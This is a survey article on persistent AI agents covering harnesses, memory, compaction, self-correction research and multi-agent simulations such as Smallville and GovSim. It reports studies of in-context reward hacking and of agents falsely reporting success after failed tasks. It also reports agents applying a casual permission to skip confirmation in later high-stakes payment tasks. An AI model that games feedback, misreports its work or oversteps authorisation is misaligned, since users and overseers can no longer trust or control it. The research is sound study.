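# Persistent AI agents and the social environments they act in

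## The parts of a persistent agent

A persistent AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with tools for acting on the world and a stored memory that carries over from one session to the next. Examples include a coding assistant that keeps notes on the same project for weeks and each member of a fleet of agents that divide up work in a shared folder. The language model usually stays the same, but the agent's behaviour often changes as it picks up habits, repeats its own mistakes and adjusts to the other agents it meets. Researchers began studying this in 2022 and 2023 with single agents that corrected themselves from their own notes, and have since moved on to simulated towns, offices, markets and forums where many agents act at once.

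*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) sets three requirements for persistence: an identity that survives a restart, lasting state that the agent owns and can change, and some use of that state in later actions. An agent can therefore be persistent without running continuously, for example by waking once a day and reading its old notes. An agent that runs around the clock but wipes its state after every request is not persistent.

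### The model and its harness

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the network again. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and in most persistent agents they stay fixed afterwards.

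The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Its output can depend only on its weights and the text of the current call, and that text has a maximum length, called the context window.

The harness is the software around the model. It assembles the text for each call, runs the tools, stores the memory and starts the next step. The term comes from software testing, where a "test harness" runs code under controlled conditions. De Macedo (2026), in *What makes a harness a harness*, sets four conditions for an agent harness: a loop of reasoning, action and observation; an interface to tools; active management of the context; and at least one control, such as a limit or a check, that works whether or not the model follows instructions. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) defines a harness more simply as a system for managing context, in which every component serves that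 end. Because a harness can influence the model's choices only through the context, this definition is useful for understanding behaviour, but less so for understanding what happens after a choice, when the harness can still block the action.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness builds a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then produces either a final reply or a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, for instance to run a command that lists the files. The harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model replies without a tool call. The prompt gets longer with every round, and a single user request can set off hundreds of tool calls, enough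 to fill the context window.

### Compaction and external memory

One remedy for a full window is compaction, which replaces a long history with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. In *Context engineering*, a programming guide from Anthropic, Isabella He (2026) gave an agent eight synthetic review articles on ageing research to compare. Without compaction, the context grew to about 335,000 tokens. With it, the harness replaced the history partway through with a summary of about 2,800 tokens. Of the six facts tested for, the summary contained all three that were central to the task and none of the three from appendix tables. When the compaction happened, the agent had just read the second batch of four articles and had not yet taken notes on them. It then ran two keyword searches and wrote its final answer without reopening those articles. This was a single run, so it only illustrates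 how a summary can determine what an agent works from for the rest of a task.

Bolin writes that Codex now compacts its context into an encrypted item, so users cannot inspect what was kept the way they could with a plain-text summary.

The other remedy is to keep information outside the context window. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines external memory as a store outside the model's parameters and working state that the agent can explicitly read from and write to. It may be a database, a searchable index or a folder of plain text files, as in the personal agent OpenClaw. Since a large store will not fit into the window, the harness or the agent has to choose which entries to retrieve, and designers have tried many scoring rules for this. Unlike compaction alone, which only extends the current session, external memory remains available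 after the session ends.

Both create a self-feedback loop, in which an agent's output, such as a critique, note or summary, becomes input that shapes its later actions.

### The loop, written out

The whole cycle fits in four lines, adapted from the formal statement by Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*:

$$c_t = H(g,\, o_t,\, R(M_t, o_t))$$

$$a_t \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t)$$

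$$(s_{t+1},\, o_{t+1}) \sim E(s_t, a_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\, o_t,\, a_t,\, o_{t+1})$$

At step $t$, the harness $H$ builds a context $c_t$ from the task $g$, the latest observation $o_t$ and what the retrieval rule $R$ retrieves from the memory $M_t$. The model, with weights $\theta$, gives a probability for each possible action, and the software samples one, $a_t$. The environment $E$ moves from state $s_t$ to a new state and returns the next observation. Then an update rule $U$ rewrites the memory. $M_t$ is everything the harness holds for the agent, both the running transcript and the saved files, so compaction is one of the updates $U$ can make.

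The weights $\theta$ have no time index, but everything else in the second line can change from step to step. A different context generally gives different probabilities, so behaviour can change while the model stays fixed. Each action also feeds into the memory, which shapes the next context and therefore the next action. This is why, as Du notes, one bad entry can do damage for many steps. Because sampling involves chance, two runs from an identical context can differ, so a single odd run is weak evidence of anything.

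Isabella He ran one follow-up task twice with the same model. With an empty memory folder, the agent read all eight articles. When it had notes from an earlier session, it followed its instructions and read only the four articles that the notes did not cover.

Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, ran a much stricter test on eleven models. Each of 256 invented tasks offered two tools, and a log showed that one had succeeded in 80 to 93% of past runs and the other in 50 to 70%. The model first wrote a lesson from a scripted run in which the better tool had failed by chance. A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, a report of that failure and one memory item, and had to choose a tool. It chose the worse tool in 11.6% of cases when the memory item was the lesson, and in 0.4% when it was an irrelevant fact. The weights, log and failure report were the same, so the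 difference comes from the memory item. Six models showed the effect clearly, while for the other five the results rule out an effect of ten percentage points or more. The effect was also much larger where the log did not state that failures were independent, and in that case avoiding a tool that has just failed is more reasonable.

### One note, three sessions

Suppose an agent looks after someone's task list, and the list stores priority as a number from 1 to 4.

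1. In the first session the user asks for an urgent task. The agent enters priority 1. The user complains that the task has landed at the bottom, because on this service 4 is the highest. The agent corrects the entry and saves a note: "On this task list, 4 is the highest priority."
2. In the second session the harness loads the note, the agent enters 4, and the task goes to the top.
3. Before the third session the service reverses its scale without announcing it. The harness loads the same note and the agent enters 4 again. The service accepts the number, the task sinks to the bottom, and the agent reports that everything is done.

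The weights are the same in all three sessions. The note is the same in the last two, and only $E$ has changed between them. An agent with no note would probably have entered 1 in the third session and been right by luck.

The example is invented, but real services have mismatches like this. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) found in *Experience Rot* that some interfaces to the task manager Todoist use 1 for the top priority and others use 4. They built two versions each of small calendar, task and mail services, had six models complete an earlier task, and in some runs switched versions before the final task without telling the models. When the documentation gave a number's range but not its meaning, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Experience with the current version raised that to 100%, while experience with the other version lowered it to 23%.

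Agents with experience mostly stopped checking the documentation. In the tests where it was complete, at most 6% of them searched it before acting, and they reported success in all but one of the 348 failed runs. In these tests the earlier task was still in the conversation. In a further set of tasks, outdated experience lowered performance by 53 percentage points when it was in the conversation, and by 20 to 30 points when it was in memory files, retrieved notes or saved scripts. Xu and colleagues did not test the reason for this difference, though agents working from notes did look things up more often.

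A note can also mislead when the service hasn't changed, if the note is broader than the event it records. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), users told agents during routine file clean-ups that they didn't need to keep asking for confirmation. Many agents recorded this as a standing rule. In later sessions with simulated high-stakes tasks, such as payments, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the required check in 66 to 81% of episodes and Claude Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%. Without memory, both did so in less than 1% of episodes.

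Bad note-taking explains only part of this. When Liang and colleagues gave agents the raw transcript of the clean-up instead of a note, unsafe actions still rose to between 10 and 60%. A transcript adds no broad wording of its own, so in those runs the model itself applied the permission too broadly when it acted. Wording also matters. *When Should Agents Remember?* (2026) found that broad, loosely worded lessons did more harm than specific ones on cases that only looked similar to the original.

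### Adding other agents

With several agents, the environment takes in all their actions at once and gives each its own observation:

$$(s_{t+1},\, o^1_{t+1}, \dots, o^n_{t+1}) \sim E(s_t,\, a^1_t, \dots, a^n_t)$$

*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) counts messages as actions, so on a shared channel one agent's action appears in another agent's observation. If the second agent saves the message, it can influence that agent's behaviour long after the exchange, and the self-feedback loop then runs through both agents. A shared resource connects agents even if they never exchange messages, since an agent that uses up a common computing budget changes what the others can do. An agent's social environment consists of the other agents and people, together with the channels, resources and rules they share.

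A convention is a shared way of acting that each member follows because it expects the others to. Agents that save finished work in a folder called "done" have a convention if each would switch to "final" once the others did. If they would all keep using "done" regardless, they only share a habit. Both produce the same behavior, so identifying a convention requires changing what the other agents do and checking whether the remaining agent follows.

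In a social dilemma, each party gains by acting selfishly, but all are worse off if everyone does. Suppose four coding agents have ten hours each. An hour on an agent's own task earns it one point. An hour on the common test suite earns two points, which the four split evenly, so the agent that did the work gets half a point. Each agent therefore scores more by working on its own task, whatever the others do. Yet if all four work on the test suite, they get 20 points each, and if none do, they get 10 each. If only one works on its own task, it gets 25 points and the other three get 15 each. "Gain" here refers only to the score or task that somebody gave the agent.

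Modelling another agent means forming expectations about what it knows, wants or will do, and acting on them. This is also a claim about behaviour and assumes nothing about inner experience. Suppose an agent tells a colleague where a file is when the log shows that the colleague hasn't seen it, but sends no message when the log shows that it has. If nothing else in the context differs, the agent's action depends on evidence about what its colleague knows. A written remark such as "she probably hasn't seen this" is weaker evidence of modelling, because a language model can write that sentence without it affecting what the model does next.

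Agents may be copies of one model or run on different models, and the difference matters a great deal. Copies share the weights $\theta$, so they differ only in their contexts and in random sampling. They can agree without communicating because the same weights favour the same default, and they tend to share blind spots. In Xu and colleagues' tests with complete documentation, Qwen3.8-Flash read back the stored result after every write and nearly always recovered from an outdated habit, while MiniMax-M3 never read back its results. Ten copies of MiniMax-M3 checking one another's work might well all miss the same error. Persistent copies diverge as their memories fill with different things, but they start from the same defaults.

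### Model, memory or environment

Surprising behaviour can therefore come from the model, the memory or the environment. The model includes its weights and the randomness in sampling. The memory includes what earlier steps left behind and the rules for selecting and shortening it. The environment includes the tools, the instructions, the resources and the other agents. The boundaries between them are partly a matter of convention, and *AtomMem* (2026) treats memory as part of the environment. A separate category is useful because memory is the part that the agent itself keeps rewriting.

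Often no single part is responsible for the harm. The priority note and the new scale, for example, caused harm only in combination. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and locates agency in the coupling between a model and its surroundings. Researchers can still study what each part contributes if they can change one part and hold the others fixed. Nakayashiki changed the memory item, Xu and colleagues changed the version of the service, and both repeated their tests on several models.

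Investigators can rarely isolate the effect of one part in a live incident, because all three parts tend to change together and nobody can replay the event with one of them replaced. The best substitute is a record of each context $c_t$. If an unexpected plan first appears in a retrieved note or another agent's message, investigators can look for who or what put it there. If it doesn't appear in either of those, or in the instructions or tool results, the model is the more likely source.

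## 2022 to 2024: Agents that correct themselves from their own notes

Researchers first built self-feedback loops to improve a model's output without retraining it. Training a large model was expensive, and outsiders couldn't change the weights of the strongest ones, but anyone could change the context. Between October 2022 and October 2023, five systems put more and more of a model's own output back into that context, from passing thoughts to whole conversation histories. The models behind them are obsolete, and their scores are a poor guide to what agents can do now. But current harnesses still use the systems' designs, and the old experiments still help show which part of a loop improved the results.

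### ReAct: thoughts as actions

In 2022 a common way to improve a model's answers was chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons step by step before it answers. It reasoned from memory and couldn't look anything up. Other systems let a model act, for instance by searching the web, but without writing out its reasoning. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, combined the two by treating a thought as one more kind of action. A thought $\hat{a}_t$ changes nothing in the environment and only extends the context:

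$$c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$$

The model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and writes the next thought. The prompt for Google's PaLM-540B included a few example runs, written by people, to show the model this format. For factual questions, the model had three actions: open the start of a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence containing a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

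ReAct's results were mixed. On HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from at least two articles, it got 27.4% right, compared with 25.7% for acting without thoughts and 29.4% for reasoning without Wikipedia. On the fact-checking test Fever, it got 60.9%, compared with 58.9% and 56.3%. Yao and colleagues read 50 failed HotpotQA runs from ReAct and 50 from reasoning alone. Invented facts or reasoning caused 56% of the failures of reasoning alone and none of ReAct's. But 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, and the model frequently got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Yao and colleagues suspected that this happened because the model always chose the most likely next token.

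ReAct did better on long tasks. In ALFWorld, a text game set in a simulated household, the best ReAct prompt solved 71% of 134 games, while the best prompt without thoughts solved 45%. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, ReAct bought a product meeting every requirement 40.0% of the time, compared with 30.1% without thoughts and 59.6% for human experts.

*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that the written thoughts explain ReAct's gains. It attributes the gains in tasks like ALFWorld to the close resemblance between the example runs and the test tasks, and in its experiments, changes as small as swapping in synonyms could upset the results. The ALFWorld score is therefore weak evidence that the written thoughts themselves made the agent plan better. OpenAI's Codex still works by alternating between model output and tool results.

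### Self-Refine and Reflexion: critiques and lessons

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, had one model write a draft, criticise it and revise it, using a separate prompt $p$ for each job:

$$y_0 = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{gen}} \,\|\, x)$$

$$fb_t = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{fb}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_t)$$

$$y_{t+1} = \mathcal{M}(p_{\text{refine}} \,\|\, x \,\|\, y_0 \,\|\, fb_0 \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, y_t \,\|\, fb_t)$$

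Here $x$ is the task, $y_t$ is the draft after $t$ revisions, $fb_t$ is the critique of that draft, and $\|$ joins pieces of text. The loop runs for at most four rounds and ends earlier if the critique indicates that the draft is good enough.

Across seven tasks, the average gain was about 20 percentage points. With GPT-4, the revised version of a chat reply won 74.6% of comparisons with the first version, and the share of programs the model sped up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. The score on school mathematics barely moved, from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues traced this to the critiques, because in 94% of cases ChatGPT's feedback on its own solution was that everything looked good. With outside feedback on whether the answer was wrong, the gain in mathematics grew to more than five points.

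Self-Refine forgets everything once the task is over. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, added a small memory that lasts from one attempt at a task to the next:

1. The agent attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt. Depending on the task it is a fixed rule, a set of tests or another call to a model.
3. If the attempt failed, the model reads the record and the score, and writes a short note on what went wrong.
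4. The harness stores the note, resets the task and lets the agent try again. It keeps only the last one to three notes.

In one ALFWorld task the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It picked up the mug, lost track of the lamp and failed. Its note recorded which desk the lamp was on, and on the second attempt it went straight there. Over 12 rounds, agents with notes solved 130 of the 134 games, while agents that retried without notes stopped improving after six or seven rounds. A game counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, so these figures aren't directly comparable with ReAct's 71%.

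For programming, the model wrote its own unit tests (small checks that a function returns the right output) and the harness ran them. On HumanEval, a set of Python exercises, GPT-4's score rose from 80.1% to 91.0%. On a similar set, MBPP, it fell from 80.1% to 77.1%. Much of the difference came from weaker tests on MBPP, where 16.3% of the programs that passed the model's own tests were wrong, against 1.4% on HumanEval, so the agent often stopped before it had a correct program.

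Shinn and colleagues also took the loop apart, on 50 hard exercises in the language Rust:

| Agent | Solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 60% |
| With written reflection, no tests | 52% |
| With tests, no written reflection | 60% |
| With both | 68% |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether its program already worked, and it damaged correct code. Tests without reflection didn't help either, because the repairs failed to address the errors the tests exposed. With only 50 exercises, each eight-point difference is just four programs, so the pattern is more suggestive than precise. On WebShop, Reflexion showed no sign of improvement after four rounds, and the notes it wrote were unhelpful.

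### Voyager and MemGPT: skills and storage

Reflexion's notes concern one task. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that carries working programs from task to task in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 proposes the next task based on the agent's inventory, its surroundings and its past successes and failures. The harness fetches the five stored programs whose descriptions fit best, GPT-4 writes a new program, and the game runs it. The next prompt includes any error messages and reports from the game, such as a shortage of planks. A separate GPT-4 call then judges from the agent's state whether the task is complete. If it is, the harness stores the program for later use. After four failed rounds, the agent moves on to another task.

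Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. It made its first iron tool after 21 rounds on average. AutoGPT, a popular agent, needed 135, and agents built on ReAct and Reflexion never made even a wooden one. The library mattered more as tasks got harder. Voyager reached stone tools no sooner with the library than without it, but it made a diamond tool in one run out of three with it and in none without. In a fresh world, the agent with its old library made a diamond pickaxe in all three tries, taking 19 rounds on average, while the agent without one succeeded twice and took 36. Each condition had only three runs. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4's choice of tasks with a random one, Voyager found 93% fewer items, and when they removed the check on whether a task was complete, it found 73% fewer.

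*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) dealt with a more basic constraint, the size of the context window. GPT-4 then had a window of 8,192 tokens, about a fortieth of what Isabella He's article-comparison task filled in 2026. MemGPT borrows from operating systems, which move data between fast memory and disk. The context holds fixed instructions, a block of key facts that the agent can edit, and a queue of recent messages. When the context is about 70% full, the harness warns the model, which can then save important information. At 100%, the harness compacts a batch of old messages into a running summary and keeps the originals in a database that the agent can search. Timed events can also start the model without a user message, so MemGPT already had most of the parts of a persistent agent.

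Each question in the main test was about a detail from one of five earlier conversations. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly when given a summary of those conversations and 92.5% when using MemGPT. The comparison mostly measures the information lost in summaries, since MemGPT could search the full text. A harder test used chains of look-ups, in which each value found was the key to the next. GPT-4 alone scored zero by the third level of nesting, while MemGPT with GPT-4 was unaffected by nesting up to the fourth level. When searching large document collections, the agent often stopped reading results before it reached the right one.

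### Can a model correct its own reasoning?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) challenged the assumption, common among researchers by that autumn, that models could find and fix their own mistakes. They argued that the best-known results depended on outside help. In several experiments, including Reflexion's on HotpotQA, the harness compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. Under that rule, even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test.

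Huang and colleagues ran the loop with and without this help. On a sample of 200 school mathematics problems, GPT-4 first got 95.5% right. When the correct answers were used to decide when to stop, its score rose to 97.5%. When GPT-4 had to decide without them, its score fell to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's score on a multiple-choice test of common sense fell much further, from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

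Some algebra shows why a good model has so much to lose. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the chance that a review fixes a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. Accuracy after the review is

$$p' = p(1-s) + (1-p)f$$

so the review helps only if $(1-p)f > ps$. At $p = 0.955$, the model must be more than 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. Stopping at the correct answer sets $s$ to zero, and then accuracy can't fall, however poor the reviews are.

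Part of the drop in accuracy came from the wording of the review request, though no wording improved accuracy. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one review when it was asked to report any serious problems. When it was asked to verify the answer and explain, accuracy fell only to 91.0%, a difference of one question.

Two further experiments weakened the case for self-correction. Self-Refine had reported a large gain on writing a text that contains 20 to 30 given concepts, but the prompt for its first draft hadn't clearly required all of them. Once Huang and colleagues added that requirement, the first draft covered 81.8% of the concepts, and revising it lowered the figure to 75.1%. They also tested debate, in which copies of one model criticise one another's answers. Debate scored 83.0% with nine responses, while a majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

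The reply to the objection was that agents can usually check their work against something outside themselves. Huang and colleagues largely agreed, and recommended using tests, search engines and calculators wherever these exist. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed the literature up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and came to a similar view. They found that self-correction worked with reliable outside feedback, and also after fine-tuning (further training) on large amounts of data. They found no convincing case of a model correcting itself through prompting alone in general tasks, except where checking was unusually easy, such as when the model could split an answer into parts and verify them one at a time.

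The difference is whether the model receives evidence it didn't write that can contradict it, such as a Wikipedia article, an error message or an empty inventory in Minecraft. Without such evidence, the same weights produce and judge the answer, so the model will often accept its own plausible mistakes. Many loops fall in between. When Reflexion's agent writes its own tests, running them shows accurately whether they pass, but the model decides what to test, and it chose poor tests on MBPP.

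### In-context reward hacking

Outside evidence also has to measure the right thing. Reward hacking means raising a score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Researchers knew it mainly from training, which changes a model's weights. In in-context reward hacking, the weights stay fixed, but the agent keeps revising its output to suit a flawed signal.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024) demonstrated reward hacking with 23 college application essays in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*. One copy of a model graded each essay from 1 to 10 and gave written advice, another copy rewrote the essay, and they repeated this five times. The experimenters varied how many earlier rounds each copy could see, which gave 92 sequences of essays per model. Three people then graded every version by the same rubric, without seeing the other versions.

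With GPT-3.5 as both writer and grader, the model's grades rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human grades fell in the last round. When GPT-3.5 graded the same essays without the history of earlier rounds, its grades stayed close to the human ones, so a general leniency towards machine-written prose doesn't explain the gap. The gap was clear when the grader and writer were given the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when the numbers differed. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies come to misinterpret the rubric in the same way, so the writer drifts towards flaws that the grader doesn't detect. Both sets of grades kept rising only for grammar and punctuation. The effect was milder with GPT-4.

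An agent can also cause harm that its feedback doesn't measure. Pan and colleagues describe a concurrent study, by a different team also led by a Pan, in which a model repeatedly revised tweets to attract more engagement from simulated readers. Both engagement and toxicity rose. The engagement signal may be perfectly accurate, so the better graders that would help with the essays are not enough here. Preventing the toxicity requires a second measurement or a limit on what the agent may write.

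### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Companies have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train models to reason at length before answering. These models catch many of their own errors, so the claim in the title of Huang and colleagues' 2023 paper no longer fits the best of them. Kamoi and colleagues had broadly allowed for this exception, since the ability comes from training rather than prompting. ReAct had given an early hint that training could work better than prompting. On HotpotQA, a 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM fine-tuned on 3,000 successful runs beat every prompting method on the 540-billion-parameter version.

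MemGPT's designers chose when to warn the model and how much to remove from its context. According to the 2026 memory survey by Huang and colleagues (a different group from the self-correction critics), developers increasingly replace such hand-written rules with reinforcement learning that teaches agents what to keep. This makes the cause of a behaviour harder to find. In 2023 anyone could read the prompt that told an agent to reflect or save a note, but a habit learned in training is stored in the weights, and changing the harness may not remove it.

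Harnesses now run some checks before the agent acts rather than after. In *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated society, software first checks each plan against the rules of the world. It repairs any step that would fail and triggers a new plan only if the repair doesn't work. Older designs remain in use. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), for example, uses a Reflexion loop that stores at most three notes.

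Voyager's library has perhaps changed the most. Huang and colleagues describe agents that write skills from their own experience, revise them later and pass them on in portable form. A skill that once passed a real test can still fail later, as the saved scripts in Xu and colleagues' experiments did when the service changed. An agent that rewrites its skills can repair such a fault, but it can also revise them based on a lucky or unlucky run, much as Nakayashiki's models did with their lessons. Over many rewrites, this becomes one source of drift. When agents share skills, an agent that fails because of a bad one may have no record of the run that produced it.

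## 2023 to 2024: The first simulated towns and shared resources

In 2023 researchers began placing many agents with memories in one shared environment. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a village called Smallville, with houses, a café, a college and shops, where 25 agents ran for two simulated days. The agents used GPT-3.5. It and the other models in these early experiments are now obsolete, and later tests on newer models have changed some of the conclusions.

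### Smallville and its memory stream

Each agent started with a paragraph describing its job, character and relationships, and the harness split this paragraph into the agent's first memories. At every step the harness gave the agent a description of what was happening nearby, and the model chose whether to carry on with the agent's plan or react. When two agents talked, the model wrote each side's lines using that agent's memories.

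Whatever an agent perceived, concluded or planned went into its memory stream, a time-stamped list of sentences. The list soon outgrew the context window, so the harness scored every memory $m$ and put the highest-scoring ones into the prompt:

$$\text{score}(m) = \alpha_1\,\text{recency}(m) + \alpha_2\,\text{importance}(m) + \alpha_3\,\text{relevance}(m)$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the harness last retrieved the memory. The model grades importance from 1 to 10 when the memory is created. Tidying a room got a 2 and asking out a crush an 8. Relevance measures how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation, by comparing lists of numbers (embeddings) that represent the two texts. The harness rescales each quantity so that the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. Park and colleagues set all three weights $\alpha$ to 1.

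Suppose a customer asks Isabella, an agent who works at the café, about the Valentine's Day party, and her stream holds just three memories. The numbers are invented, and each arrow points from the raw value to the rescaled one.

| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The refrigerator is empty" (1 hour ago) | 0.995 → 1.00 | 2 → 0.00 | 0.20 → 0.00 | 1.00 |
| "Maria will help decorate for the party" (20 hours) | 0.905 → 0.49 | 6 → 0.67 | 0.80 → 1.00 | 2.16 |
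| "I quarrelled with my sister" (40 hours) | 0.818 → 0.00 | 8 → 1.00 | 0.30 → 0.17 | 1.17 |

If the prompt has room for one memory, Isabella talks about the decorations. If the customer asks why she looks upset, the relevance values might be 0.20, 0.25 and 0.75. The quarrel then scores highest, at 2.00, compared with 1.25 for the decorations and 1.00 for the refrigerator.

Rescaling gives small differences a lot of weight, so recency counts as much as importance even though the raw recency values differ by less than 0.2. Retrieving a memory also resets the time used to calculate its recency, which makes it more likely to be retrieved again. This feedback loop works even when the agent writes nothing new.

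Agents answered some questions poorly when they relied only on raw observations. When asked which acquaintance he would spend an hour with, an agent called Klaus picked the dorm neighbour he passed most often. Park and colleagues therefore added reflection. Two or three times a day, when the importance grades of recent events totalled more than 150, the model read the latest 100 memories and wrote three questions about them. The harness retrieved memories for each question, and the model wrote conclusions that cited those memories. The conclusions were also added to the stream, so later reflections could build on them. With reflection, Klaus chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

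Agents also planned each day in five to eight blocks, which the model broke into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the agent Klaus ate lunch at 12:00, 12:30 and 1:00.

To find out what each part contributed, Park and colleagues interviewed the agents and had 100 people rank the answers by believability. On a scale similar to chess ratings, the full design scored 29.9, compared with 26.9 without reflection and 25.6 without reflection or planning. Answers that crowdworkers wrote in character scored 23.0, and agents with no access to the stream scored 21.2. All the agents had lived through the same two days with the full design, and the researchers removed parts only for the interview. The ratings therefore measure how well an agent talks about its life, and don't show whether the village would have behaved differently without reflection or planning.

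### The party

At the start, only an agent called Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew about her party. Two days later, eight agents knew about Sam and thirteen about the party, counting Sam and Isabella. Park and colleagues traced each agent's knowledge to a conversation in its memory. The share of agent pairs who knew of each other rose from 17% to 74%. Of the twelve agents invited to the party, five came to the café at the right time. Of the seven who didn't come, three cited other commitments, and four said they were interested but had never planned to go.

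Many errors came from retrieving memories. One agent, Tom, remembered planning to discuss the election with Isabella at the party, but wasn't sure there was a party. Other errors came from the model's general knowledge, as when an agent credited her neighbour Adam Smith with writing *Wealth of Nations*. Agents also walked into shops that had closed and into a one-person bathroom that was occupied. They were too agreeable as well. Isabella rarely turned down a suggestion for the party, even a Shakespeare reading or a networking event, and she later expressed an interest in literature that she had picked up from the others.

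The party is the best-known result, and it can be read in two ways. On the first reading, the agents coordinated. Nobody programmed the guests to come, and they could learn the time and place only through conversation. The plan could have failed at many points, since Isabella had to remember to invite people and they had to remember to turn up. Seven of the twelve agents invited stayed away, so an invitation didn't guarantee attendance.

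On the other reading, the model was continuing a familiar kind of story. The researchers had put the party, with its time and place, into Isabella's first memories, and had written Maria's crush on Klaus into her description. Maria then invited Klaus. Training had made GPT-3.5 polite and cooperative, and agents gave up nothing by going to the party, so a model that continued the text in the most natural way would have had some agents go to the café.

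Each reading explains a different part of the result. The agents passed the facts to one another through memory and conversation, which a script in the model's weights could not have done. Their willingness to help and to attend probably came from the model and their starting descriptions. The experiment does not show that guests came because they expected others to come. Testing that would require telling a few guests that the rest had cancelled and seeing whether they still went.

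In *Sentipolis*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reran the original design for twelve simulated hours on newer models, including GPT-5.2, as a baseline for agents with a stored emotional state. They graded the agents' conversations rather than checking whether the agents held parties. Adding the emotional state roughly doubled the scores for emotional continuity. This suggests that in the original design a quarrel often had little effect on the agents' next meeting, even with a much better model.

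In *Project Sid* (2024), the company Altera put up to 1,000 agents into Minecraft, but the largest runs overloaded the server, and the results on culture come from a single run with 500 agents. Twenty of those agents were priests told to spread Pastafarianism, a parody religion. The researchers counted any agent that said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster" as a convert from then on, even if it was making fun of the priests. An experiment on taxes had better controls. After agents voted to lower a 20% tax, they paid about 9%, and when the researchers blocked the change in the law, payments stayed level. But the researchers had written the tax law and the voting system themselves. They also acknowledged that models trained on human knowledge cannot show how institutions such as democracy arise from nothing.

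### GovSim: five agents and a lake

Attending a party in Smallville required no sacrifice. GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave agents a reason not to cooperate. Five copies of one model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately and at the same time. The harness then reveals the catches, the agents talk, and the remaining fish double in number:

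$$h_{t+1} = \min\Big(100,\; 2\big(h_t - \textstyle\sum_i r_{i,t}\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_t$ is the stock at the start of month $t$ and $r_{i,t}$ is agent $i$'s catch. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. The agents can safely take half the stock each month, which is 10 tons each when the lake is full. Over twelve months that gives each agent 120 tons. If each tries to take 12 tons instead, the stock drops from 100 to 80 to 40 and runs out in the third month, leaving each agent with 32 tons.

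Piatti and colleagues ran this game and two mathematically equivalent ones, about grazing sheep and polluting a river, five times each per model.

| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average months |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 9.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 6.9 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 6.6 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 4.5 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 3.9 |
| Eight others | 0% | 1.0 to 1.8 |

Most of the weaker models emptied the lake in the first month, before the agents had talked to each other. For the four best models, removing the conversations raised overuse by about 22%. More than half of what the agents said was negotiation. They usually agreed on a limit at or below the safe one, but these agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the other agents persuaded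 the newcomer to take less.

A selfish agent that thinks ahead also wants fish next month, so survival is not a good measure of selflessness. Much of the failure seems to have come from poor foresight. In separate tests without a group, no model chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time, and models that were better at working out the safe limit also lasted longer in the game. That correlation may reflect general ability, since stronger models tend to be better at both.

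The same doubt applies to the most striking result. Piatti and colleagues tested universalization, the idea from moral philosophy of asking "What if everybody did that?" They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink next month. Groups then lasted four months longer on average. But the harness had calculated that amount, so the sentence gave agents the sustainable limit as well as the moral reasoning. A fair control would give agents the number without mentioning everyone else.

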